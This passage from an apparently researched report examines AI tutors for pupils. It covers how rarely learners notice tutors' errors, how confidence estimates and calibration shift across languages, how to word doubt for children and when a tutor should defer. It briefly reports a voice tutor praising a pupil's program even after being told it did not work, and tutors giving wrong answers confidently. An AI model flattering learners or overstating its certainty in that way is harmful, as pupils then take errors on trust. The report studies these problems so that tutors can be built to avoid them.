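Dey, Gnesdilow and colleagues (2024), in *Potential Pitfalls of False Positives*, found much the same in younger pupils. American eighth-graders wrote essays about the physics of roller coasters, and a program checked each essay for six key ideas, putting a tick beside those it found and a question mark beside the others. In a sample of 60 essays, it was wrong in 91 of 360 judgements. Pupils worked on the idea in their revision in 15 of the 67 cases (22 per cent) where the program had ticked an idea that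 was missing, compared with 22 of the 24 cases (92 per cent) where it had overlooked one that was there.

The 92 per cent figure covers pupils who revised something they had already included because the chart suggested it was missing, so it does not measure how often pupils noticed errors. In both situations, most pupils followed the chart even though they knew it could be wrong. Dey and colleagues found no significant link between leaving wrongly ticked ideas alone and later test scores, but they had complete data for only 34 of the affected pupils.

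These results are a reason for developers to treat praising a wrong answer as a more dangerous error than marking a right answer wrong. When a tutor is unsure whether an answer is right, asking the pupil to explain it is safer than writing "Great work".

### Why some learners gained from wrong feedback

One experiment seems to contradict this. In *When LLMs Hallucinate*, Steinbach, Bhandari and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 252 learners to four groups and gave them twelve maths problems. One group received correct feedback written by a language model, one received feedback that was wrong half the time, one received feedback that was always wrong, and one received no feedback. Learners whose feedback was always wrong still improved, and they improved more than those who received none.

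These learners also spent longer on the problems and were more confused than the group without feedback. Steinbach and colleagues suggest that the learners noticed the errors and thought harder as a result. This is plausible, but the experiment did not isolate noticing as the cause.

Several differences could explain why these learners gained while those in the statistics experiment lost so much:

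| Possible explanation | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency of errors | Feedback that is always wrong soon loses a learner's trust | Significant gains reported for the groups with 0 and 100 per cent wrong feedback, but not for the 50 per cent group |
| Type of error | A wrong hint may look odd, while wrong praise is welcome | Students in the Illinois study missed most wrongly passed answers |
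| Prior knowledge | Learners who half know a topic can find the fault | Those who knew more maths were better at rating wrong feedback as inaccurate, but did not gain significantly more |
| Task | Learners can improve on a question they have seen before | The maths tests before and after used identical questions |
| A visible right answer | Learners can see that the explanation doesn't lead to it | Model answers were on screen in Illinois, and students still missed most wrongly passed answers |

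The frequency of errors seems to be the most important difference for anyone running a real tutor. Learners have good reason to trust a tutor that is right in 19 of 20 replies, and it makes its errors in the same confident tone. Of the four groups, the one with half-wrong feedback is closest to this situation, and the researchers do not report a significant gain for it. The statistics experiment is therefore the better guide, though settling the question would take a single experiment that varied both the type and the frequency of errors.

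Showing the correct answer probably helps learners notice a tutor's errors if they have a reason to look at it. A pupil just marked wrong may compare the stored solution with the tutor's explanation line by line, but one marked right will probably go on to the next question.

### Right answers with wrong explanations

A tutor with stored solutions may give the right answer but explain it badly. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024), in *Don't be Fooled*, tested the effect of this on 160 American adults, who classified photographs of buildings as Art Nouveau, Art Deco or Georgian. The control group classified 12 buildings without help, while the others had help from GPT-4o. All participants then classified six more on their own. Of those who had help, some saw only the model's classification, while others also saw a correct or an incorrect explanation. Afterwards, participants described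 each style in their own words, and a language model scored the descriptions.

| Help received | Correct during practice | Correct later, without help | Score for describing the styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% | 57.2% |
| Classification only | 87.9% | 65.4% | 62.4% |
| Classification and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Classification and wrong explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% | 54.6% |

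People who had seen wrong explanations later did about nine points worse on their own than people who had seen correct ones, a difference of roughly half a building out of six. The difference was significant before Spitzer and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons (p = 0.043) but not afterwards (p = 0.085), so the evidence is only suggestive.

The same people still scored 12 points higher than those who had practised without AI. They had seen the right label on most of the photographs and could learn from the labels even though the explanations were wrong. But they described the styles worse than people who had seen only the labels, and this difference remained significant after correction. Their descriptions were also slightly worse on average than those of the group without AI, although that gap could easily be chance.

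Scores on a school test that asks only for final answers could therefore rise while pupils' understanding gets worse. For instance, a tutor may correctly teach a pupil that chlorophyll makes plants green, but wrongly add that chlorophyll is a food the roots take from the soil. A multiple-choice question about the name of the green substance would miss the false idea, but asking pupils to explain their answers would reveal it.

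### What children noticed about a voice tutor

In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini*, Jacobs, Berning and Kiesler (2026) gave a voice tutor to 23 pupils aged 9 to 13 at a German school who were learning Scratch, in which they build programs from coloured blocks. The tutor used a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fairly small language model from 2025, which received images of the pupil's screen and made errors of its own.

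The tutor had a real mistake to discuss, or invented one, in 603 of its turns, and it missed a real mistake in 61.5 per cent of these. About 17 per cent of its 1,170 turns about the task contained a central factual error. Every pupil encountered missed or invented mistakes, but only seven agreed that the tutor sometimes talked nonsense or made mistakes. Nine disagreed, and the other seven chose the middle option. Nine pupils also trusted the tutor's answers to always be correct, although they had watched a video explaining that the answers might be wrong.

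These figures count pupils who noticed at least one error, so the share of individual errors they noticed may be much lower. Only 54 of the pupils' 1,216 spoken prompts corrected the tutor, and some of those corrected its tone or pace. Their most common reply was "yes". In one conversation, a pupil said yes to a question about how two blocks fitted together, and the tutor confirmed an arrangement that was not on the screen.

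A few pupils did notice the tutor's errors. Jacobs and colleagues recorded one pupil complaining to someone nearby that the tutor gave praise even when told that the program was not working. Errors are easier to notice in Scratch than in an explanation of photosynthesis, because a pupil can run the program and see the cat walk the wrong way.

The study also suggests that testing a tutor outside class can understate its errors. Before the lessons, one of the researchers tried the same tasks in a quiet room with a studio microphone, describing one mistake at a time, and the tutor missed only 15.7 per cent of mistakes. In class, the microphones picked up interruptions and other voices, and the children gave very short answers. Jacobs and colleagues could not tell which of these differences caused the extra errors. They also counted turns rather than mistakes, so one uncorrected mistake could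 be counted several times.

The studies of children described here took place in Germany, the United States and Japan. Pupils in Freetown or Kano may have weaker English, fewer books and less experience of chatbots, so they may notice a tutor's errors at a different rate. A buyer there needs to measure that rate with local pupils.

### How many errors remain

The first part of the earlier formula for taught errors, *N* × *e* × (1 − *d*), gives the number of errors that learners fail to notice. The invented tutor in the previous section was wrong on 5 per cent of items in English and 14 per cent in Hausa. If it gave 1,000 answers in each language, the results would be:

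| Language | Wrong answers | Left if learners notice 15% | Left if they notice 30% | Left if they notice 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50 | 42 or 43 | 35 | 20 |
| Hausa | 140 | 119 | 98 | 56 |

If English-speaking learners notice 15 per cent of a tutor's errors, Hausa-speaking learners would have to notice about 70 per cent to be left with as few unnoticed errors. No study described here found that learners noticed close to 70 per cent of the wrong answers that the tutor had accepted.

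The table also shows that when learners detect few errors, improving the tutor's accuracy helps more than improving detection. In Hausa, doubling the detection rate from 15 to 30 per cent would remove 21 of the 119 remaining errors, while halving the tutor's error rate would remove about 60. A builder with a limited budget should therefore usually improve the tutor's accuracy first.

The 15 per cent figure is a reporting rate, so it may understate how many errors learners noticed. In the Illinois survey, 17 of 36 students said they had noticed errors without reporting them. Students in that survey reported only 2 of 52 wrong answers that had been marked correct. In the interviews, where a researcher asked directly whether each answer was right, students recognised 16 of 50. The interviews also made students think longer about the feedback, so unreported errors explain only part of the difference.

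Learners in the statistics experiment may therefore have noticed more than 15 per cent of the errors. But they were adults or college students who had a textbook and a search engine and were offered money for finding errors. Most pupils in low-income schools have none of these advantages. These two biases work in opposite directions, and it is unclear which is larger. Until a local test gives a better figure, 15 per cent is reasonable for planning, and assuming more than 30 per cent would be rash.

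### Teaching pupils to check

Researchers have tried several ways of making learners more careful, but the studies here do not compare how often pupils with and without lessons in checking notice errors. Nagashima, Hladký and Rief (2026), in *Warning About AI Fallibility Increases Help-Seeking in an Intelligent Tutoring System*, found that a warning made Tokyo seventh-graders ask for more hints, but their tutor made no errors, so the study could not test whether the warning helped pupils notice them.

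In the most ambitious attempt, Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026) ran workshops where 115 American pupils aged 8 to 18 built their own chatbots (*How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*). When a pupil's instructions were vague, the software secretly replaced good replies with plausible wrong ones. Older pupils could ask a second model to check a reply, or compare two models side by side. They also tested each other's chatbots and recorded the errors they found.

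Middle and high school pupils rated their awareness of AI errors higher after the workshops. Those ratings measure how well pupils think they understand the problem, which may differ from how many errors they can find. There was also no untrained group for comparison. The planted errors stopped once a pupil wrote clear instructions, which may have misled pupils, because real models can be wrong however good the instructions are.

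For some pupils in the workshops, a chatbot could be trustworthy without being accurate. Ten of the 34 hobby chatbots that middle school pupils built gave wrong or nonsensical answers on purpose, and one pupil still considered such a chatbot fairly trustworthy because it did what it was meant to do. A teacher who asks a class whether it trusts the tutor should also ask whether the tutor's answers are always right.

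Getting learners to explain their reasoning seems more promising. In the Illinois interviews, students recognised far more wrong answers that had been marked right than in the survey, and right answers marked wrong did no clear harm. Li and colleagues think that explaining their reasoning aloud may have protected the students. But students were not randomly assigned to the interviews or the survey, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A teacher can try this cheaply by having one pupil in each pair explain to the other why the tutor's answer is right before they move on.

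Practice on wrong solutions may also help. Nagashima and colleagues cite research in which pupils who studied and corrected wrong worked examples understood the ideas better than pupils who studied only correct ones. Pupils in such exercises are looking for errors, though, while a pupil using a tutor gets no warning that a reply is wrong. A teacher could prepare pupils for this by handing out printed tutor replies, some right and some wrong, without saying which are which.

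The best checks use knowledge that pupils already have. If a tutor claims that the solution of 3*x* + 5 = 20 is *x* = 6, a pupil can use multiplication and addition to find that 6 gives 23 instead of 20. In the fractions example, a pupil who cannot yet add 1/2 and 1/3 may still see that 2/5 is less than 1/2, so it cannot be the sum. Such checks let beginners catch errors in topics they have not yet mastered, but a teacher has to teach them topic by topic, and many facts in history or science cannot be checked this way.

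The tutor's design can make checking easier. In their 2026 follow-up to the statistics experiment, Li and colleagues found that shorter replies helped learners detect errors involving faulty logic but did not lead them to consult other resources more often. Shorter replies would also suit pupils who read poorly.

Tiffany Li, who led the statistics experiment, suggests keeping a chatbot out of the first lessons on a topic and using it for revision, when learners know enough to question it. This is harder in a school that wants a tutor because nobody there can teach the topic well. Such a school could introduce the topic with stored, checked lessons and allow open conversation with the chatbot afterwards.

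A school system can test whether its lessons on checking a tutor's replies are effective. It could choose half of its classes at random to receive the lessons, then give every pupil in both groups 20 tutor replies on familiar topics, ten of them wrong, and ask whether each is right. The wrong replies should include several that praise a pupil's mistake. Researchers should count both the errors that pupils catch and the correct replies that they reject, since a class that rejects every reply would catch every error. Teachers should then go through the wrong replies with the pupils, so that pupils don't learn errors from the test.

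## How a tutor should tell learners that it is unsure

Learners notice few of a tutor's errors on their own (about 15 per cent in the statistics experiment), so a builder may want the tutor to point out its doubtful replies. This requires an estimate of how likely each reply is to be wrong, and a signal that learners understand and act on. The estimates are less reliable outside English, and few researchers have tested the signals on children. For now, the safest design is probably to give learners a specific way to check the reply themselves, because this can work even when the estimate is poor.

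### Where a confidence estimate comes from

A language model has no built-in way to measure whether its answer is true, so developers use indirect signs. *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026) lists four kinds: the model's probabilities, agreement among repeated answers, the model's check of its own answer, and the confidence it states when asked. Developers can also compare the model's answers to the same question in different languages.

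#### Word probabilities

The software can score an answer by the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers don't score lower just for being long. For three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.9, the score is (0.9 × 0.5 × 0.9)^(1/3), or about 0.74. This adds almost nothing to the tutor's running costs, but only some providers let developers see the probabilities.

A score based on the model's word probabilities measures how predictable the wording was, which is only loosely related to whether the answer is true. A correct answer that could be phrased in five ways may score lower than a wrong one with a single obvious phrasing. In a long explanation, one false step can have little effect on the score because dozens of other words were easy to predict. If the model has already written out its working, the final answer mostly copies the last line, so its probability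 is high even when the working is wrong.

Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov (2026), in *Shared Doubt*, tested this score on Qwen3 8B, a small open model, with short factual questions. In Spanish, Russian and Japanese, a right answer scored higher than a wrong one between 70 and 81 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. But the scores were off by about 60 points, mostly because they were far too high. Word probabilities can therefore help a developer rank answers by how doubtful they are, but pupils should never see the raw number.

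#### Stated confidence

The simplest method is to ask the model how sure it is, from 0 to 100. This adds only a few tokens and works with any provider, but the number often has little to do with whether the answer is right. In tests described in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), none of seven leading models gave a usable stated confidence. The spread of the model's word probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

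*Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) traced inflated confidence to a small set of components inside the model that respond to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether that answer is correct. Stated confidence was still somewhat useful in Kyriakou and colleagues' test, where right answers got a higher number than wrong ones 67 to 75 per cent of the time, but a developer who has a choice should use something else.

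#### Agreement among repeated answers

The software can ask the model the same question ten times, with some randomness, and count how often the most common answer appears. Seven matching answers out of ten would give a confidence of 70 per cent. This works without access to the model's probabilities, but it costs about ten times as much and can delay the reply. A developer could limit the cost by repeating only the final answer, not the whole explanation.

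Asking a model the same question several times can catch occasional slips, but not mistakes it makes consistently. A model that reads *saa mbili* as 2 am will probably do so nearly every time, so the software would report high confidence in the wrong bus time. Explanations are also harder to compare than numbers, because two replies can express the same idea in different words.

#### Agreement between languages

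An error caused by the model's weak Hausa may not appear when it answers in English. To check for such errors, the software can translate the pupil's question into English, have the model answer in both languages, translate one answer so that both are in the same language, and compare them. This requires at least two answers and two translations.

In *MKA*, Duwal (2025) tried a larger version with small models and 200 questions per language. The software translated each question into six other languages, collected six answers, translated them back and kept the one most like the others. If the answers differed too much, it withheld a reply. The best score rose from 24.5 to 42.0 per cent in Bengali and from 28.5 to 34.2 in Swahili, but fell from 39.0 to 29.4 in Yoruba, probably because the Yoruba translations were poor. The later scores also give credit for withholding wrong answers, so not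 all of the gains come from more right answers.

The method therefore works worst in languages with poor translation, where a tutor needs it most. Two matching answers are also weaker evidence than they seem, because many models reason in English whatever the language of the question, so the same reasoning mistake can produce both answers.

#### Signals inside the model

A developer who runs an open model can also train a small classifier to predict, from the numbers the model computes internally, whether an answer is right. The classifier adds almost no cost per reply. Kyriakou and colleagues trained one on French questions and used it in other languages without further training. On one set of questions, it ranked a right answer above a wrong one 82 per cent of the time in Spanish but only 64 per cent in Japanese. They did not test it in a low-resource language, and they expect it to do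 worse in languages less like the one it was trained on.

### Calibration and how to measure it

Calibration is the match between how confident a system says it is and how often it is right. If a tutor is well calibrated, about 80 of every 100 answers with 80 per cent confidence are correct. To measure it, testers sort answers into bands by confidence and compare the average confidence in each band with the share of right answers. Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average of these gaps, with each band weighted by its number of answers:

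ECE = Σ (answers in band / all answers) × |average confidence − share right|

The invented tutor from the earlier test answered 258 of 300 Hausa items correctly. Its confidence scores might look like this:

| Confidence band | Answers | Average confidence | Right | Share right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 200 | 97% | 184 | 92% | 5 |
| 80–89% | 50 | 85% | 40 | 80% | 5 |
| 60–79% | 30 | 70% | 21 | 70% | 0 |
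| Below 60% | 20 | 55% | 13 | 65% | 10 |

ECE = (200 × 5 + 50 × 5 + 30 × 0 + 20 × 10) / 300 ≈ 4.8 points

The table shows that doubt messages would be of limited use, even with an ECE as low as 4.8. If the tutor expressed doubt about every answer below 80 per cent confidence, pupils would see the message on 50 answers, 16 of them wrong. The other 26 errors would appear without a warning. Raising the cut-off to 90 per cent would flag 26 of the 42 errors, but also 74 right answers.

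A useless confidence score can still have a low ECE. A tutor that got 86 per cent of its Hausa answers right and reported 86 per cent confidence in every one would have an ECE of zero, but its scores would not show which answers were wrong. Kyriakou and colleagues found something close to this when they had Qwen3 8B check its own answers. In Spanish, the ECE on one set of questions was 19 points, far lower than for word probabilities, yet wrong answers scored higher than right ones about 70 per cent of the time. Testers should therefore also report how often a right answer gets a higher score than a wrong one.

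### How calibration changes between languages

In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2025) measured calibration for eight families of small open models. On multiple-choice exam questions, Llama 3's expected calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) was 4.6 points in English, 23.8 in Swahili and 28.3 in Hindi. In Yoruba it was only 8.2, because the model's low confidence roughly matched its low accuracy. It got just 27 per cent of those questions right, barely better than guessing among four options.

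The direction of the error also varied. Llama 3 tended to be underconfident outside English, while Aya, a multilingual model, was overconfident in all its languages, including English. Qwen3, which was trained on text in 119 languages, had nearly the same ECE in English as elsewhere. These models are now old, but their results show that a developer cannot assume a tutor will be overconfident, or underconfident, in a new language.

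In *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence*, Du, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested 25 of the best open models that choose among fixed options and give each a probability. A tutor does a similar job when it marks an answer or picks a pupil's misconception from a list. All 25 models were less accurate in every other language than in English, and on average their confidence fell only half as much as their accuracy. For the last column of the table, the researchers took the confidence level above which English answers were 95 per cent correct and applied it to the other languages.

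| Language | Change in accuracy from English | Change in confidence | Correct above the English cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | −1.8 points | −0.9 points | 93.5% |
| Arabic | −4.1 | −1.8 | 92.4% |
| Hindi | −4.8 | −2.9 | 91.3% |
| Swahili | −7.3 | −3.9 | 90.6% |
| Tamil | −7.8 | −5.0 | 90.0% |

A tutor that used the English setting in Tamil would thus make twice as many errors among the answers it presented as safe. The problem was much worse for knowledge questions than for reasoning questions, where accuracy and confidence fell equally, so a maths tutor may be easier to calibrate than a science tutor. The underlying model also mattered a great deal. Models built on Qwen3.8 lost 13.6 to 17.8 points of accuracy in Tamil, while the others lost 2.9 to 5.7.

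*One Confidence Threshold, Unequal Coverage* (Yao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports a different problem, which is that a model can be less confident in its correct answers in Swahili than in English. The study sent 1,000 short requests, each in 51 languages, to three commercial models that had to identify what the user wanted. OpenAI's gpt-6-luna correctly identified "what's the time" as a question about the time in both languages, but gave that answer a probability of 0.98 in English and 0.52 in Swahili. Overall, its confidence reached 0.9 for 72 per cent of its correct English answers and only 51 per cent of its correct Swahili ones. Expected calibration error (ECE) did not reveal this difference. The gap was larger, at 25 to 33 percentage points across the three models, for requests that speakers of 16 African languages wrote and human translators put into English.

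These two results are compatible. The tutor's confidence can drop from English to Swahili, but by less than its accuracy does. Pupils using it in Swahili would then see more right answers marked as unsure, and more wrong answers without a warning, than pupils using it in English.

Developers can correct part of this miscalibration with temperature scaling, which divides the model's raw scores by a single number to make its probabilities more or less extreme without changing its answers. Du and colleagues fitted this number separately for each language on 500 questions with known answers, which cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 4.1 to 2.9 points. Using the number fitted for English in every language made the models underconfident. Temperature scaling cannot help the tutor tell right answers from wrong ones, because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence.

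People should write or translate the questions for this test. Du and colleagues found that overconfidence grew by 1.9 points on questions translated by people but did not grow on questions translated by a language model. A test set translated by a model could therefore lead a developer to trust a badly calibrated tutor.

Further training can also worsen calibration. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found that training on examples in well-resourced languages could make models much more confident in low-resource languages but hardly more accurate. A developer who trains a tutor on English lessons should then remeasure its calibration in the pupils' language.

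### Phrases of doubt carry different force

Even a well-calibrated tutor has to put its doubt into words, and a phrase that makes an English speaker cautious may not have the same effect in translation. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) had models answer exam questions in English, French, German, Japanese and Mandarin, using weak phrases such as "I think" or strong ones such as "I'm certain". GPT-4o followed the habits of each language, so it used weak phrases in 59 per cent of its Japanese answers and strong ones in 80 per cent of its Mandarin answers. When it used a strong phrase, it was wrong 11 per cent of the time in English and 15 to 18 per cent in the other languages.

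Bilingual participants then saw hard geography questions, each with the beginning of a reply, and chose whether to rely on the reply or look up the answer. They relied on replies that expressed certainty 66 per cent of the time in English and 79 per cent in Japanese. They also relied on hesitant replies more often in Japanese, presumably because Japanese speakers often soften statements they are sure of. Multiplying reliance by GPT-4o's error rate gives a 7.5 per cent chance in English, and 11.7 per cent in Japanese, that a person would accept a wrong answer phrased with certainty.

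GPT-4o is an old model, so its error rates matter less now than how people interpret phrases that express uncertainty. Rathi and colleagues studied only adults and well-resourced languages, so nobody can infer from their study how a 12-year-old understands "perhaps" in Hausa or Krio. A developer can find out by showing local pupils the same reply with different phrases and asking whether they would copy each version or check it first. If a polite phrase doesn't change their answers, the tutor needs a blunter one.

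Leaving out such phrases also affects how much people rely on a reply. Rathi and colleagues note that people tend to rely even more on a plain statement than on one worded to stress certainty. Once a tutor marks some replies as doubtful, pupils may assume all the others are correct, including the 26 unmarked errors in the Hausa example.

### What doubt and warnings do to learners

Mark Steyvers and colleagues at UC Irvine (2025) found that adults generally overestimate how accurate language models are, and that they judge that accuracy better when answers include phrases that express doubt. But a learner also has to know what to do when a tutor expresses doubt.

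Li and colleagues (2026) tested a science and maths chatbot that expressed doubt in every reply. Learners adopted fewer of its wrong answers, but the effects on learning were mixed. One likely reason is that constant doubt doesn't show learners which replies are wrong, so they may dismiss good explanations too. Li and colleagues conclude that the chatbot's expressions of doubt have to be more credible, and that learners need help to keep working when they stop using it.

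The shorter replies in the same experiment helped learners notice faulty logic but did not lead them to other resources. Even a short message should therefore name a book the learner can check, a sum they can work out or a person they can ask.

Nagashima and colleagues tested a warning on 252 seventh-graders in Tokyo, who practised equations with a cartoon fox named Maddox. Some pupils saw a pop-up that began "Maddox can make mistakes" and urged them to think critically. The others saw one that only asked them to read the messages carefully. The pop-up appeared three times, once for each new method the tutor introduced.

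Pupils who saw the warning asked for 1.09 hints per step, compared with 0.75 for the others. They did not make significantly fewer errors (0.49 against 0.46 per step) or take significantly longer. People had written all the fox's hints in advance, and none contained errors for the pupils to catch. Class cancellations kept many pupils from taking the final test, and Nagashima and colleagues reported no learning results.

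Pupils who ask for more hints might be thinking more, or just depending more on the tutor. These pupils asked the same fox they had been warned about, and a tutor that did make errors could repeat its first mistake in a second hint. A builder should therefore count how often pupils check an answer elsewhere, and not treat extra questions to the tutor as a sign of caution.

Lower trust may not lead pupils to use a tutor less. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026), students trusted human experts more than AI but relied on AI more, because AI was easy to reach and they did not fear being judged. Only eight students took part, but the same reasons could apply in a crowded classroom, where a pupil who doubts the tutor may have nobody else to ask.

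Young pupils may also prefer a tutor that sounds sure. In the workshops run by Ozturk and colleagues, pupils set how confidently their own chatbots spoke, from 1 (hedged) to 3 (direct). The average setting was 2.68 for elementary, 2.62 for middle school and 2.29 for high school pupils. The age groups attended different kinds of workshop, so age may not be the only cause. But builders should be prepared for younger pupils to think less of a tutor that hesitates.

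### Choosing a signal

| Design | Example | What the builder needs |
|---|---|---|
| Standing warning | "This tutor can make mistakes" on the first screen | A sentence pupils understand |
| Doubt on selected answers | "I'm not sure about this one" | A confidence estimate tested in the pupils' language |
| Confidence mark | A green, yellow or red circle beside the reply | The same estimate, and a lesson on what the colours mean |
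| Specific check | "Put 4 back into the equation" | A suitable check for each kind of question |
| Spoken signal | "Check this one" before the answer | A phrase or sound that pupils have practised with |

#### A standing warning

A standing warning that the tutor can be wrong is honest and costs nothing, and the Tokyo result suggests that pupils respond to it at first. It also covers errors that no confidence estimate would catch. However, it doesn't tell pupils whether a particular reply is reliable, and they may soon stop noticing it. The Tokyo pupils used the tutor for only about half an hour in total, so that experiment could not show whether the effect lasts. In the German study of a Scratch tutor, some pupils trusted every answer despite a video warning. A standing warning is a reasonable minimum, but builders should not rely on it to protect pupils from errors.

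#### Doubt on selected answers

If the tutor expresses doubt rarely and is usually right to do so, pupils have a reason to pay attention. In the Hausa example, the 80 per cent cut-off puts a warning on one answer in six, and about a third of those answers are wrong, compared with 14 per cent of all answers. It is uncertain whether pupils would keep checking if the answer is correct in about two out of three warnings.

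Telling pupils that the tutor is unsure can also do harm when the doubt is about their own work. In the Illinois programming study, some students made good answers worse after the program rejected them. When a tutor doubts a pupil's work, it should ask for the pupil's reasoning instead of saying that it is unsure.

#### A confidence mark

A tutor can show how sure it is with a coloured circle, which learners can understand without reading and which takes up little space in a short message. Ozturk and colleagues used software that showed a bar from 0 to 100 beside each reply, so that pupils could notice when a confident sentence came with a low score. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were less confident in their own decisions when the AI showed low certainty, but only by about a quarter of a point on a seven-point scale.

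A coloured confidence mark looks more exact than it is. A green circle beside a wrong answer may be worse than no mark, and a confidence cut-off set using English answers would put green circles on more wrong answers in Tamil or Swahili. Children may not know what 70 per cent confidence means, and a colour doesn't show them what to do next. These marks are therefore better shown to teachers than to pupils.

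#### A specific check

A check lets pupils find out for themselves whether an answer is right. It depends much less on calibration, because the tutor can attach a check to every equation, whether or not the confidence estimate is low. Checking is also useful maths practice, and pupils would need the skill in an exam.

Checking an answer takes time, though, and a pupil who makes a slip in the check may reject a right answer. A badly chosen check can also make a wrong answer seem right. If the tutor has misread 3*x* + 5 as 3*x* − 5, its answer will fit its own version of the equation, so the pupil must use the equation from the book or the blackboard. If an answer can only be checked with a book or a teacher, telling the pupil to check it doesn't help in a school with neither to spare.

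#### A spoken signal

The tutor should say aloud that it is unsure, because some pupils read poorly and an ordinary phone call has no screen to show a warning. It should say this before the answer, since a pupil may start writing as soon as the tutor gives a number. A hesitant tone of voice is too subtle, especially on a noisy line, and its meaning may vary between languages as much as a phrase's does.

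A voice tutor also has to separate doubt about what the pupil said from doubt about the answer. If it may have misheard, it should repeat the number it heard and ask whether that was right before answering. Shashidhara and colleagues found that early struggles with the Delhi voice tutor sometimes led pupils to reflect, but more often frustrated them when nobody helped. A tutor that keeps asking pupils to repeat themselves could frustrate them too, so after two failed attempts it might let them type the question or choose from a list.

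#### Does doubt discourage pupils?

Admitting doubt might discourage learners, especially a struggling pupil who hears that even the tutor doesn't know. The mixed learning effects in the 2026 experiment are a reason for caution, but its chatbot expressed doubt constantly. None of these experiments tested occasional doubt on pupils in a low-income school. Pupils in Delhi valued their chatbot's patience and lack of judgement, and a message can keep that tone if it presents the doubt as the tutor's problem and checking the answer as a small task the pupil can manage.

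Most maths tutors should start with specific checks and a warning that is always shown. They should mark selected answers as doubtful only after tests in the pupils' language have shown that those answers are wrong much more often than the rest.

### Two messages a 12-year-old could act on

The first is for a tutor that has solved 3*x* + 2 = 14:

> I think *x* = 4. Let's check. Let's put 4 in place of *x* in the equation in your book. What do you get on each side? Do they match?

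The second is for a science lesson in Hausa, where the tutor may have chosen a word that the teacher does not use. Here it is in English:

> I'm not sure I have the right Hausa word for "evaporation". Look for the word in your class notes. If it isn't there, ask your teacher before you write mine down.

Both messages name one doubtful thing and one action, and neither blames the pupil. A teacher should write them in the pupils' language, because a literal translation may weaken "I'm not sure". The builder can then watch about ten pupils use each message, with some wrong answers mixed in among the tutor's right ones. If pupils read the message aloud, nod and still copy the answer, the message needs rewriting.

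## When a tutor should hold back an answer, and who takes over

When a reply is too doubtful to send even with a warning, the tutor can defer, passing the question on instead of answering. Under plausible assumptions, a tutor should defer whenever its answer has less than about an 88 per cent chance of being right. Deciding who takes over is harder, because a teacher with a full class has time for only a few of these questions.

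### A rule for holding back

A tutor should defer when the harm it can expect from answering is greater than the cost of passing the question on. Let *p* be the probability that the answer is right, *d* the detection rate, *L* the harm from an error the learner doesn't notice, and *C* the cost of deferring. The answer is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, and the learner misses the error with probability 1 − *d*. The tutor should therefore answer only when:

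(1 − *p*)(1 − *d*)*L* < *C*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *C* / ((1 − *d*)*L*)

*L* and *C* can be in any unit, as long as both use the same one. Suppose a deferral makes a pupil wait two minutes and an unnoticed error takes twenty minutes to reteach later. In units of two minutes, *C* is 1 and *L* is 10. With a detection rate of 0.15, the tutor should answer only if *p* is above 1 − 1/(0.85 × 10), or about 0.88.

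The tutor can only estimate *p*, and its estimate may be too high. If it overstates its accuracy in the local language by 10 percentage points, it should answer only when its stated confidence exceeds about 98 per cent. If it overstates its accuracy by 12 points or more, even 100 per cent stated confidence would be too low, and the developer would have to recalibrate the tutor before letting it answer.

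| Assumption changed | Answer only if the chance of being right is above |
|---|---|
| None | 88% |
| Learners notice no errors | 90% |
| Learners notice 60% of errors | 75% |
| An unnoticed error does twice the harm (*L* = 20) | 94% |
| Deferring costs three times as much (*C* = 3) | 65% |
| Deferring costs a fifth as much (*C* = 0.2) | 98% |

When learners notice few errors, the exact detection rate hardly matters compared with the time lost by deferring. If a calculator can take over in seconds, the tutor should use it almost every time, but if the pupil would wait six minutes for a teacher, the tutor can accept a higher risk of error. The harm from an error also depends on the question. A false rule about fractions may cause trouble for years, while a wrong date in history probably won't, so developers could ask teachers to set *L* separately for a few types of question.

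The rule assumes that whoever takes over is always right. If the fallback also gives wrong answers, and learners fail to notice them as often as they do the tutor's, the threshold falls by the fallback's error rate. A fallback that is wrong 5 per cent of the time lowers the threshold from 88 to 83 per cent.

### Answering more questions or making fewer errors

*Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers* (2025) uses *coverage* for the share of questions a system answers and *selective risk* for its error rate on those questions. Raising the confidence cut-off usually lowers both. The table shows by how much for the invented Hausa tutor from the earlier sections, which got 42 of 300 items wrong. The last column adds 8.5 for each wrong answer (a harm of 10, reduced by 15 per cent because learners notice that share of wrong answers) and 1 for each deferral.

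| Tutor answers when its confidence is | Questions answered | Wrong answers given | Right answers withheld | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anything | 300 (100%) | 42 (14%) | 0 | 357 |
| 60% or more | 280 (93%) | 35 (12.5%) | 13 | 318 |
| 80% or more | 250 (83%) | 26 (10.4%) | 34 | 271 |
| 90% or more | 200 (67%) | 16 (8%) | 74 | 236 |
| Never high enough | 0 | 0 | 258 | 300 |

The 90 per cent cut-off costs least. This is consistent with the rule, because answers with a confidence of 80 to 89 per cent were right only 80 per cent of the time. But at that cut-off the tutor hands over a third of all questions, about three quarters of which it would have answered correctly. A lower cut-off would withhold fewer right answers but give more wrong ones. To reduce one problem without worsening the other, the developer needs a better confidence estimate or a better model.

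### Eight fallbacks in order of cost

The order below is approximate, since some fallbacks cost money and others cost somebody's time.

| Fallback | Suits | Fails when |
|---|---|---|
| Calculator or algebra program | Sums and equations | The tutor has misread the question |
| Stored solution checked by a teacher | Questions from the course | The pupil asks something new or uses another valid method |
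| Textbook passage | Facts and definitions | The pupil reads poorly, or the book is in another language |
| Same answer in a better-supported language | Pupils who read both languages | The pupil reads no English |
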